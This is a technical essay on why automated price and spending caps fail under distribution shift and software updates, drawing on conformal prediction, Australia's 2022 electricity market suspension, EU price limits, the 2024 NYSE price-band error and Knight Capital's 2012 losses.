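How much damage a distribution shift can do to a cap depends on where the cap's numbers come from. The $60 cap on a storm fare works even in conditions nobody anticipated, because the software has both numbers it needs to compare, the proposed fare and the limit. Many other caps rely on estimates or old data. A company may have to approve a repair before anyone knows the final bill, or calculate a limit from last month's prices.

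| Kind of cap | Example | What a shift can break |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on a known price | A fare of at most $60 | The purpose of the cap, though the software still enforces it |
| Cap on an estimated quantity | Approve a repair only if it should cost less than $125 | The estimate, and with it the cap |
| Relative cap | At most 10% above last week's price | The reference price |

Some caps belong in two rows. For example, a cap set 10% above a model's estimate of the "fair" price depends on both an estimate and a reference price.

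### Caps on an estimated cost

Suppose a company lets software order repairs that cost up to $125 each. The bill arrives after the work, so the software checks an upper bound on the cost. Past costs followed a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, so only 1% of repairs cost more than $123.30. The software uses $123.30 as its bound and approves the repairs because that is below $125.

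Then the supplier raises its prices, and the mean goes up to $115. The old bound is now much closer to the middle of the curve:

(123.3 − 115) / 10 = 0.83 standard deviations above the mean

About 20% of repairs now cost more than the $123.30 bound, up from 1%. The share that exceeds the $125 cap rises from 0.6% to 16%. Average costs rose by only 15%, but a bound designed for rare failures lies in the thin tail of the cost distribution, where a small shift in the mean greatly changes the share of costs above the bound. The software's check still passes because it compares the old $123.30 bound with the $125 cap.

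### Conformal prediction

The bound of $123.30 relied on costs following a bell curve. *Conformal prediction* is a way to calculate a bound without assuming any particular curve. It uses a *calibration set*, a group of finished jobs that the developers did not use to train the forecasting model. With 999 such jobs, the calculation is as follows:

1. For each job, subtract the forecast from the actual cost.
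2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 990th error.
4. Add it to the forecast for the next job.

With n calibration jobs and an accepted failure rate α, the software takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The next job's cost then has a probability of at least 1 − α of being within the bound.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the new job is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 errors. It exceeds the 990th of the old errors only if its rank is 991 or higher. That covers ten ranks out of 1,000, which is 1%. (With fewer than 99 calibration jobs, the formula asks for a rank that doesn't exist, so the method can't give a finite 1% bound.)

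Here, "like the old ones" means that the jobs are *exchangeable*, so every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. A price rise after calibration breaks this condition because the expensive jobs now come last. The forecast in the repair example was always $100, so conformal prediction would also have given a bound of about $123.30 and would have failed just as often.

The guarantee is also an average over all jobs. If a tenth of the repairs happen in storms, the bound could fail for 10% of storm repairs and no others, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%.

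### Correcting for a shift

Weighted conformal prediction can help if the mix of jobs changes but each type of job costs the same as before. Suppose repairs average $100 on dry days and $130 in storms, with a standard deviation of $10 either way, and the forecast doesn't include the weather. If 10% of the jobs in the calibration set took place in storms, the bound that 1% of repairs should exceed is about $142.80. If half of all repairs then take place in storms, 5% will exceed that bound.

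To correct this, the software weights each calibration job by its type's current share divided by its old share. A storm job gets a weight of 50/10 = 5, and a dry job gets 50/90, or about 0.56. The bound rises to about $150.50, and the failure rate returns to 1%.

The guarantee then holds again, provided the weights are right. Developers have to estimate them, which makes the guarantee approximate. The method also needs examples of the new conditions. If the calibration set has only a few storm jobs, the bound depends almost entirely on those few, and if it has none, no weighting can make up for their absence. Weighting by the weather would not correct for the supplier's price rise, which made the same repair more expensive in any weather.

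*Adaptive* conformal methods don't need to know what has changed. They raise the bound after each failure and lower it slightly after each success. The original method does this by adjusting the failure rate that it uses to choose the calibration error. A later version adjusts the bound itself:

new bound = old bound + step × (failure − α)

Here "failure" is 1 if the cost exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a step of $10 and an α of 1%, a failure raises the bound by $9.90 and a success lowers it by 10 cents. After the supplier's price rise, the correct 1% bound is $138.30. Two failures raise the bound from $123.30 to above that level. On average, the first failure would come after about five jobs and the second about 20 jobs later.

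This method has a guarantee even if costs change in the worst possible way. Suppose no repair can cost more than $200. A failure can occur only while the bound is below $200, so the bound never goes above $209.90, which is at most $86.60 above its starting point. Since the bound's total change equals the step times the number of failures in excess of 1%, T jobs can have at most

0.01 × T + 86.60 / 10 = 0.01 × T + 8.66 failures

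That is 18 in 1,000 jobs or 108 in 10,000. Another refinement makes the steps smaller over time. If they don't shrink too quickly, the long-run guarantee still holds, and the bound settles at the right level when costs are stable. But with smaller steps, the bound takes longer to catch up with the next price rise.

A long-run average doesn't guarantee anything about the next job, however, and a repair that exceeds the bound can still cost up to $200. All 18 failures could also be among the 100 jobs that the software approved, in which case 18% of approved jobs would exceed their bounds. The software also needs the cost of every job to keep adjusting the bound, but it gets no cost data for jobs it refuses. In the example, the bound rises above the $125 cap after the first failure. The software then refuses all repairs, so it gets no new data to show whether prices have come back down.

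Conformal methods are therefore useful for deciding how cautious to be, but they don't turn an estimate into a hard cap. For that, the company needs a limit that doesn't depend on an estimate, such as a fixed quote from the supplier or a card that declines any charge above $125. If the company is the seller, it can promise the customer a maximum price and pay for any overrun itself, so that a bad forecast reduces its profit instead of raising the customer's price above the cap.

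### Shields with an outdated model

The shield for the traveller with $500 relied on a small model of the environment in which the cheapest hotel cost $90, and distribution shift can make such a model wrong.

Other shields work with probabilities. Suppose a shield allows a 20-step plan only if the model puts the chance of breaking the budget at 1% or less. If the model's probabilities are wrong by up to half a percentage point at each step, which is too little for most developers to notice, the errors can add up to ten percentage points over the plan, and the true chance of breaking the budget could be as high as 11%.

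One remedy is to plan for a range of conditions. If the shield allows for a hotel price of up to $130, it removes all flights above $370. The plan then works as long as the hotel costs no more than $130, but the traveller may miss a good $400 flight on a day when hotels are cheap.

### Reference prices that move too slowly or too quickly

A cap of 10% above last month's average price becomes too tight if the seller's costs double overnight. Updating the reference price every day avoids this but makes the cap very loose, because a seller can raise the price by 10% a day and reach a 95% increase in a week (1.1⁷ = 1.95) without breaking the rule. Uber's emergency ceiling in New York had a similar weakness. The reference price can also be wrong, as happened in 2024 when the price bands that limit sudden moves in US shares failed.

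No single updating speed suits every shift. A reference price that updates slowly protects buyers from a seller who pushes prices up on purpose, while one that updates quickly lets sellers pass on a real increase in costs. Software can't distinguish these two causes of rising prices from prices alone.

### Australia's emergency cap in June 2022

A fixed cap doesn't rely on an estimate or reference price that could go wrong, but it can end up at a level that makes no sense. This happened in Australia's National Electricity Market, according to *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), a report by the market's operator, AEMO. Generators offer electricity at prices they choose, and a program calculates a price for each region every five minutes. If a region's prices over seven days added up to more than A$1,359,100, an emergency cap of A$300 per megawatt-hour (MWh)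 took effect automatically. A week has 2,016 five-minute periods, so the threshold corresponded to an average price of about A$674 per MWh.

By mid-May 2022, gas was trading at $30 to $50 per gigajoule. A power station that burns ten gigajoules of gas to generate one MWh would have spent $300 to $500 on fuel alone, so under the cap it would have lost money on almost everything it sold. Coal power stations were also struggling to get enough coal.

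On 10 June, as prices approached the threshold, generators began to withdraw capacity before any cap applied. Queensland crossed the threshold on the evening of 12 June. Generators there then offered even less electricity, and the price the program calculated before applying the cap became extremely high. The rules also capped prices in regions exporting to Queensland, but those regions' seven-day totals used the uncapped prices. New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria all crossed the threshold the next evening.

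AEMO responded by ordering generators to make capacity available. The orders covered 260 megawatts on 12 June and 4,945 megawatts three days later. These orders and other emergency measures prevented AEMO from having to cut off any customers, despite forecast shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand. But its automated systems could not handle so many manual instructions, and on the afternoon of 15 June it suspended the whole market. Normal pricing returned on 23 June, and AEMO lifted the suspension the next day.

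The shortage had other causes besides the cap. By 14 June, breakdowns and maintenance had taken about 6.6 gigawatts of large power stations out of service, about 20% of maximum winter demand. The weather was unusually cold, and wind and solar output was low. Still, the timing of the withdrawals and the price of fuel both suggest that the cap made the shortage worse. The cap also gave large electricity users less reason to cut their consumption. On the evening of 10 June, before the cap, large users in New South Wales and Victoria had cut theirs by about 630 megawatts, mostly to avoid high prices. The *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022), from the Australian Energy Council, an industry body, argues that the capping rules "greatly inflamed" the situation.

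The suspension also distorted the measure that had triggered the cap. While the market was suspended, AEMO used a schedule of prices from four weeks earlier, none of them above $300 (*Market suspension FAQs June 2022*, AEMO 2022). These prices counted towards the seven-day total, and a full week of them could add up to at most 2,016 × $300 = $604,800, less than half the threshold. The suspension had lasted more than seven days when normal pricing resumed on 23 June, so the total would have been under the threshold however scarce fuel still was. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, later recognised this problem, and under its final rule (AEMC 2026) periods with suspension prices no longer count towards the total.

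Australia then doubled the emergency cap to $600, mainly to cover generators' costs. AEMC (2023) kept it at that level until June 2028, although its advisory panel had recommended $500. In AEMC's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2026), the panel recommends keeping the cap at $600 until June 2032 without adjusting it for inflation. It argues that the adjustment is unnecessary if the cap covers the running costs of the most expensive generator the market needs.

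That condition may not last. The market's ordinary price cap, which applies outside emergencies, does rise with inflation. For 2026–27, AEMC converted a base value of $20,700 in 2022 dollars into $23,200, a 12% increase. The same adjustment would have raised the $600 emergency cap to about $672. A power station that needs ten gigajoules of gas per MWh would lose money under the $600 cap if gas went above $60 per gigajoule. The panel reviews the emergency cap every four years, but in 2022 rising gas prices made the old cap too low within weeks.

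### A European limit that rises by rule

The European day-ahead market, where buyers and sellers trade electricity for the following day, raises its maximum price automatically after prices come close to it. *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026), a rule from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, sets the initial maximum at €4,000 per MWh. The maximum rises by €500 if the price in any area exceeds 70% of it in at least two trading periods, on at least two different days within 30 days. The increase takes effect 28 days later, and price spikes during that wait don't count towards another increase.

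With a maximum of €4,000, the trigger is a price above €2,800. After one increase, the maximum is €4,500 and the trigger is €3,150. Because of the 28-day delay, the maximum can rise at most about 12 times a year, for a total of €6,000.

An earlier version of the rule reacted much faster, raising the maximum by €1,000 after a single trading period above 60%. In August 2022, prices in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reached €4,000 for one hour, and a notice from the power exchange EPEX SPOT, *Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC to be set to +5,000 EUR/MWh* (2022), announced an increase for September. The rule made the increase automatic, but the people in charge evidently stopped it. According to ACER's *Decision No 01/2023* (2023), Luxembourg's regulator objected that the limit should have risen and that the procedure contained no way to suspend it.

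ACER then chose smaller steps because new power stations and reductions in demand take time. If the limit rose several times in quick succession, consumers would pay producers more and get little or no extra electricity. The power exchanges wanted a stricter trigger of five hours spread over three days, but ACER thought this could leave the limit too low for too long.

The trigger counts trading periods, so its effect depends on how long they are. Two hours of high prices meet the condition when periods are hourly, but half an hour is enough when they last 15 minutes. Two national regulators asked ACER to reconsider the wording before the move from hourly to 15-minute periods planned for 2025, but the 2026 rule still requires two periods. The rule does address another source of misleading prices. If part of an area's trading becomes disconnected from the European market, few buyers and sellers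 may remain, so ACER no longer lets prices there trigger an increase in the cap.

A brief crisis can raise the maximum permanently. Several regulators wanted to lower it after calm periods, partly because traders may have to deposit more money as security when the maximum is higher. ACER refused because under EU law a raised maximum applies until the next increase.

The rule also sets a minimum price, which can be negative when there is too much electricity. In spring 2026, prices fell below −€350 on two days within a week, and four weeks later the minimum went from −€500 to −€600. The NEMO Committee announced the change in *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026).

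Europe's limit avoids the Australian problem largely because it isn't meant to protect anyone from high prices. It exists partly because the program that matches buyers and sellers might otherwise fail to find a price. Several European regulators insisted on calling it a technical limit rather than a cap, and EU law says there should be no maximum wholesale price. A ride company could adopt the same rule and raise its $60 cap whenever fares came close to it, but riders would then lose their protection in the weeks when they needed it.

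### How sellers price near a limit

A shift can also change what sellers and their software do under an existing cap. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) simulated two competing sellers whose costs rose in occasional jumps. Each seller's algorithm learned by trial and error to choose one of 15 markups, from 50% below cost to 200% above it. On a scale where 0 is the normal profit under competition and 1 is what a monopoly would earn, profits over 50 runs averaged 0.27 without inflation and 0.32 with it.

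They also stopped the learning, paired trained algorithms at random and put them in a new market. Profits were 0.29 without inflation and 0.33 with it, so the algorithms did about as well as before. But this was a mild test, because with the paper's settings costs would have risen by only about 7% in total.

Tinoco and colleagues conclude that inflation encourages implicit coordination between the sellers, but their results support this only weakly. The effect of inflation is small by their own measure. Colluding sellers would also need some punishment to discourage undercutting, such as a price cut in response. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded with a cut in only two of the 50 runs.

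The simulation had no price cap, but it suggests what would happen under one. In both conditions, the algorithms mostly charged about 60% more than their costs. At a cost of $36, that means charging $57.60, which is within a $60 cap. If the cost rose by 10% to $39.60, the algorithm would propose $63.36 and the clamp would start cutting its prices to $60, which still leaves the seller a good profit. If the cost rose above $60, the seller would lose money on every sale and would do better to stop selling. The clamp works identically in both cases, so the company has to compare the cap with its costs to tell them apart.

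A cap may also raise prices. Two shops that would normally compete until they charged $50 are not allowed to agree on a higher price, but a public cap of $60 gives both an obvious number to choose without talking to each other. Economists call this a *focal point*. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found signs that US credit-card lenders in the early 1980s tacitly colluded at the maximum interest rates set by individual states. Keeping a cap secret, as the Philippine regulator did with Grab, removes the focal point but prevents customers from checking their fares against the cap.

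Prices that gather at a limit don't prove collusion, though. In Australia, generators have often bid at or near the minimum price of −$1,000 because each wanted to avoid having to reduce its output. According to AEMC, the number of five-minute periods with prices within a dollar of the minimum peaked at more than 500 in the 2020 financial year and fell to 15 in 2025, even though the minimum stayed the same. AEMC attributes the decline partly to a change in how the market pays generators, which made such bids less attractive, and partly to new contracts that expose generators to negative prices.

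A threshold that triggers a cap can also affect prices. AEMC's panel considered counting only prices above $300 towards the seven-day total. It saw a risk that generators with market power would use the $300 line to keep the emergency cap from taking effect. They could, for instance, charge $299 all week and add nothing to the total. Under the current rule, the same prices would add about $603,000.

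### Whether emergency caps reduce supply

The Australian case is an argument against an emergency cap when raising the cap would increase supply, which is often but not always true. Suppose there are four power stations of 1,000 megawatts each, with running costs of $200, $280, $350 and $450 per MWh. Under a $300 cap, only the first two can cover their costs. Raising the cap to $600 makes all four worth running and doubles the supply. But if the two expensive stations have broken down, the higher cap adds no electricity. If the price then rises from $300 to $600, customers pay an extra $600,000 an hour for the same 2,000 megawatts.

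Much of the dispute depends on whether extra supply exists, costs more than the cap and can arrive in time. In June 2022, some Australian power stations could have run at a higher price, while others had broken down or lacked coal.

Opponents of caps also argue that some power stations run for only a few hours a year and have to earn back their building costs in those hours. Italy's energy regulator made this argument to ACER and warned that capping prices could endanger supply. A station that never gets built because of a cap won't appear in any report on the emergency, so this long-term effect is hard to measure.

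Very high prices can bankrupt the companies that buy electricity for households, and one failure can lead to others, which is a main reason for Australia's emergency cap. Higher limits also cost customers money in normal times. In 2023, the AEMC estimated that raising the ordinary price cap and the seven-day threshold could increase household and business electricity prices by an average of 2.7% by 2028, though it expected savings in the long run. The Justice and Equity Centre, an advocacy group, argues in its *Submission to AEMC’s Reliability Panel in response to the 2026 Reliability Standard* (2025) that the ordinary cap has become less important for investment and should come down.

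In 2026 AEMC's panel found that to meet the existing reliability target in every region, Australia would have to raise its ordinary cap and threshold beyond what customers think reliable power is worth. The panel recommended leaving both unchanged and relaxing the target from an average of 10 minutes of unmet demand per year to 16.

A cap on what customers pay doesn't have to limit what suppliers receive. Australian generators can claim compensation when the emergency cap doesn't cover their costs, though AEMC's panel wants the cap high enough that claims are rarely needed. A ride company could likewise charge the rider $60 during a storm and pay the driver $80. The fare cap wouldn't change, but the company would need a separate budget for the $20 difference, with its own cumulative cap.

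## Keeping the cap in force through updates

A cap can fail even in a calm market if the company or one of its suppliers has changed the software. An update can affect six parts of a pricing or purchasing system. A clamp outside the model protects well against some of these changes but not at all against others.

| What changes | Does an external clamp still enforce the cap? | Sign of a failure |
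|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes, if the clamp can still find the proposed price | More or fewer proposals above the cap than usual, or proposals with no price |
| The prompt | Yes, but a cap that exists only in the prompt may disappear | More proposals above the cap |
| The table of caps | It enforces whatever the table contains | Values that differ from the approved ones |
| The enforcement code | Not reliably | Executed prices above the cap, or more payments than checks |
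| The data feed for the reference price | It enforces a cap calculated from the wrong price | A cap that jumps when the market hasn't moved |
| An outside service's interface | It limits the number the company sends, which the service may read differently | Customers pay a different price from the one the company sent |

The software usually keeps running after such a failure, so an engineer who watches only for crashes will miss it. If somebody changes the $60 cap to $600 by mistake, the clamp still checks every fare. The only visible difference is that it rarely lowers one, even during storms.

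### A new version of the model

A clamp limits a new model's fares as it did the old one's, as long as it can find the price in the model's output. Suppose a purchasing program reads the price from a certain field, and a new version of the model moves that field. The program treats the missing price as zero and approves a $90 dress because zero is below the $75 cap.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found changes of this kind when it ran small programming tasks on several versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 still produced the requested JSON, a common format for structured data, but three newer models returned empty JSON. The tests were manual and small, so they show what can change but not how often. Enforcement code can easily protect a cap against such changes by refusing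 any proposal in which it doesn't find a price.

A cap that exists only in the prompt has no such protection. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 met a range of requirements before and after an update. Most results changed by less than 1% or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Requirements that the prompt didn't state were almost twice as likely as stated ones to get worse by more than 20%, and 5.9% of them did. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that a reader could skim.

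Stating the cap in the prompt therefore helps, but judging by these figures, performance on about 3% of stated requirements still got much worse. The models date from 2024 and the examples concern the style and content of answers, so the rate for a spending limit in a current model could be quite different.

A company can also update a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. If the examples are chats in which sales staff gave generous discounts, the model may learn to do the same despite its prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* compares only released versions, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

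Some updates may arrive without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a hint of a hidden change, but a model's answers can vary from run to run even without an update.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) has a stronger case. It studied agents that adapt to an evaluator, with one dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that the protocol and version name were the same, and concluded that the model must have changed without notice. This is plausible, but it is a single case, and the zeros could also come from a fault in their software. Either way, even a company that always requests the same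 version by name should repeat its tests from time to time.

Repeating only the tests that an update is likely to affect would save work, but these are hard to identify in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which answers get worse. One sign, a shift in the probability the model assigns to an answer, looked useful for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but much weaker for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on the same programming problems.

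### A marketplace that changed a discount field

Companies that sell through an online marketplace send it their prices in a format the marketplace chooses. In *The Risk Engineering Behind a 1 Million SKU Automated Pricing Engine*, an engineer who writes as troodi (2026) describes how one marketplace changed its format without telling anyone. His software had been sending "null", meaning an empty value, to remove a discount. After the change, the marketplace expected a zero instead, and it misread the discounts of about 15% of the sellers who used his system.

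Suppose a seller ends a 20% discount on a $50 lamp. The seller's software sends the $50 price with an empty discount field, but the marketplace now ignores empty fields, so the old discount stays in place and customers still pay $40. A clamp in the seller's software can't detect this because the $50 price it checked was correct. This error loses the seller money, but a new delivery charge could push the total customers pay over the cap in the same way.

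According to troodi, his system detected unusual price changes, froze the affected prices and restored the last safe ones, which contained the losses. It also compares the price the marketplace displays with the price it sent, which should catch almost any change of meaning. troodi designed the system himself, and he gives no figure for the losses. He also reports that incidents fell from 3% to 0.1% as the system developed, but doesn't define an incident. If he means 0.1% of the 500,000 daily price updates, that is still 500 incidents a day.

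### The US price bands in June 2024

US stock markets use price bands to set a maximum and minimum price for trades, relative to a stock's recent price. A central data service publishes the bands, which it sets a certain percentage above and below the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, according to *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The first band of the day generally depends on the opening price. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses.

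The percentage for Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares was 10%, so at an average price of $622,000 they could trade between $559,800 and $684,200.

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) oversees this service for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The CTA was introducing new software for opening prices on the morning of 3 June 2024, according to *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024). Between 9:30 and 10:27, the service published wrong bands, and trading halted in about 40 stocks. Around 9:50, about a dozen trades in Berkshire shares went through at $185.10, down from a close of $627,400 the Friday before.

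It isn't obvious how a wrong band could lead to such a price, because anyone selling Berkshire shares should first have been matched with the buyers offering over $600,000. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading made this objection in a post that Markets Media (2024) reproduced. In Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024), he gave the likely explanation that brokers cancelled their waiting orders when the wrong bands arrived, so hardly any normal offers were left. This was his understanding of the events, and the public notices from NYSE and CTA don't mention it.

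NYSE and other exchanges cancelled all Berkshire trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, according to The TRADE's *NYSE Equities technical issue triggers market uncertainty*. That threshold is 3% below $622,390, which is close to the last normal price. NYSE also reviewed halts in other stocks to identify those caused by incorrect price bands, and said it would consider cancelling trades in those stocks too.

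The new software was very probably the cause. In a notice quoted by The Stack (2024), CTA first wrote that the problem "may have been related to a new software release", then two sentences later described the wrong bands as "due to this software release". CTA solved the problem by switching to a second data centre that still ran the previous version. The recovery alone doesn't prove that the release was at fault, because CTA changed data centres as well as software. CTA didn't explain the error in the new version in the notice.

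Berkshire's share price still rose sharply after normal bands returned. During the halt, many small investors had placed orders with no price limit, hoping to pay about $185 a share. Trading resumed at $648,000, and the price reached $741,971 within 98 seconds, according to *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024). Galik runs Interactive Brokers, whose clients were among the buyers. With a 10% band, a trade at $741,971 is possible only if the reference price is at least $674,519. The trades that the band was supposed to limit had therefore raised the reference price by at least 4% in less than two minutes.

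The exchanges refused to cancel these trades because they were within the published bands. Galik estimates the losses at tens of millions of dollars. He suggests that after a halt caused by an exchange's own systems, the reference price should give substantial weight to the last orderly price, with that weight falling to zero over five to ten minutes. Like any slowly updating reference price, this one could also delay a genuine price change.

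Maintenance can distort a reference price without any new code. The SEC found that on 23 January 2023, NYSE staff started the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance and later sent the shutdown command to the wrong system. An automated check failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff blamed the unfinished maintenance alone and marked the check as passed. Data from the backup then caused the main system to treat the opening auctions of 2,824 stocks as complete.

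Without auctions, the first trades of the day set the reference prices, and some were far from the market price. Trading paused in 84 stocks, and exchanges had to cancel more than 4,000 trades. At 9:48 NYSE announced that all systems were operational, because its staff monitored whether each stock was open for trading but not whether its auction had taken place. NYSE now checks the auctions themselves and requires a second person's approval before anyone can mark a failed check as passed.

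### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

A faulty update did far more damage at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's program SMARS divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 NYSE was due to start a new trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote code to take part. It intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a *flag* (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers that had the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server that didn't.

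Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete, but nobody noticed because it wasn't in use.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

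At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. To stop the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders then activated it there too.

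In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

Knight had several limits and controls, but none of them stopped the orders.

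| Limit or control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Price limit of 9.5% above the best offer or below the best bid | It didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unexplained trades | No program blocked new orders when the account exceeded it |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They didn't count orders that were still waiting |
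| Checks on incoming customer orders | They ran before SMARS, where the fault was |
| Monitoring screen | It showed positions only after the trades and didn't display the limits, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy |

The price limit would have done little even if it had applied. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. Most of the trades were at unremarkable prices, but there were far too many of them. Knight lacked two controls that would have stopped the orders much earlier: a hard cumulative cap on the whole firm's positions, and a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which could have detected that the customers' orders were already complete.

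Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

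### A procedure for changes

A company can prevent most of these failures by taking five steps, in this order, with every change:

1. Keep the caps separate from the model and under version control.
2. Rerun the cap tests.
3. Release the change to a small share of traffic.
4. Confirm the cap on every server.
5. Keep a rollback ready that restores the cap as well as the code.

*Version control* is software that records who changed a file and when, and can restore any earlier version. If the caps are in a separate file, an engineer can replace the model without changing them, and a second person can approve every change to a cap. Approval takes time, which is a problem when an emergency cap must take effect within minutes. A ride company can solve this by letting one authorised person lower a fare cap immediately but requiring two to raise it.

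The cap tests should run after any change, including a new fee or a small correction to the prompt. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents, which would suspend an agent as soon as its model's provider releases a new version and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. Suspension is sensible if the limit exists only in the prompt, but harder to justify if the price cap is enforced outside the model, because the cap stays in force while the tests run. The rule also can't catch changes that the provider doesn't announce.

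*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update to the model on a permanent set of requests and on a new set from changed conditions. It also suggests measuring drift, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If 30 of 1,000 stored requests change from a refusal to a purchase, the drift is 3%, and someone should look at those 30. But if both versions buy the same dress, one for $60 and the other for $74, the drift is zero, so a company should also compare the proposed prices.

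Releasing the change to a small share of traffic limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. In troodi's system, a new feature goes first to internal stores, then to sellers who volunteer after being told of the risk, and then to a limited set of products. A small release takes time to reveal rare faults, though. Suppose a company makes 17,000 pricing decisions a day and sends 1% of them, or 170, through the new version. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the chance that it appears on the first day is:

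1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ = 16%

A 95% chance requires about 3,000 decisions, which would take nearly 18 days. The company can shorten this by sending more traffic through the new version once the first day or two have gone well.

For a gradual installation to reveal a fault, the traffic also has to use the part that changed. Knight's gradual installation revealed nothing, presumably because no orders for the new NYSE programme arrived until 1 August. Ordinary traffic doesn't trigger an emergency cap either, so the company has to test the cap with artificial proposals. While two versions run side by side, they need a shared record of spending.

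To confirm the cap on every server, the company can check which versions of the code and cap table each one has, then send it a test fare of $340 and check that the result is $60. The company has to contact each server by name, because tests routed like ordinary traffic can miss a faulty one. If one of eight servers is faulty and each test goes to a random server, ten tests will miss the faulty one 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰ = 0.26). The list of servers shouldn't come from the person or program that installed the update, because a server left out of the installation would then also be left out of the check. A server that fails the check should stop receiving traffic until someone repairs it.

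New settings should also have new names. If Knight had used a new flag, the server without the new code would presumably not have started Power Peg. The orders might have failed, but that would have cost far less than $460 million.

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. CTA's rollback fixed the price bands, but Knight's spread its fault to seven more servers, so engineers need to test the version they plan to return to. They also need to restore compatible versions of the code and the caps. Suppose the new version stores the $60 cap as 6000 cents, and the old version reads caps in dollars. If the company restores only the old code, the cap becomes $6,000.

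Restoring everything to last week's state is risky too. It could delete an emergency cap that began yesterday, or reset the spending totals and let an agent spend the same budget again. The rollback should restore the old code and format but keep the current caps and spending totals. If the engineers can't confirm the cap after the rollback, they should stop the system. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they were trying to repair SMARS while it was still sending orders.

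## Testing the cap and checking it in operation

A company that reruns its cap tests after every update also needs to know how strongly a pass indicates that the cap will hold. The simplest method is sampling, in which engineers run the system on many typical cases and count how often the executed price exceeds the cap. Sampling works on any system, including a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but supporting a strong claim requires a very large number of tests.

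### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a system breaks its cap in a share p of its decisions. The chance that n independent tests show no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, testers rule out any p that would have given a clean sample less than a 5% chance, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a large number of tests, n, produces no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded.) So 10,000 clean tests support a violation rate below 0.03%, but a system that makes a million decisions a day could still break its cap about 300 times a day. The flagship models' 0.0% failure rate in 720 negotiations is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%.

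To show that the same system breaks its cap at most once a year, engineers need

3 × 365 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 billion clean tests

That is as many decisions as the system makes in three years. A computer that checks 1,000 fares a second would finish in under 13 days, so testing a clamp this way is feasible. Testing a language model at one cent per answer would cost about $11 million. If the tests find one violation, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, they have to restart the count from zero.

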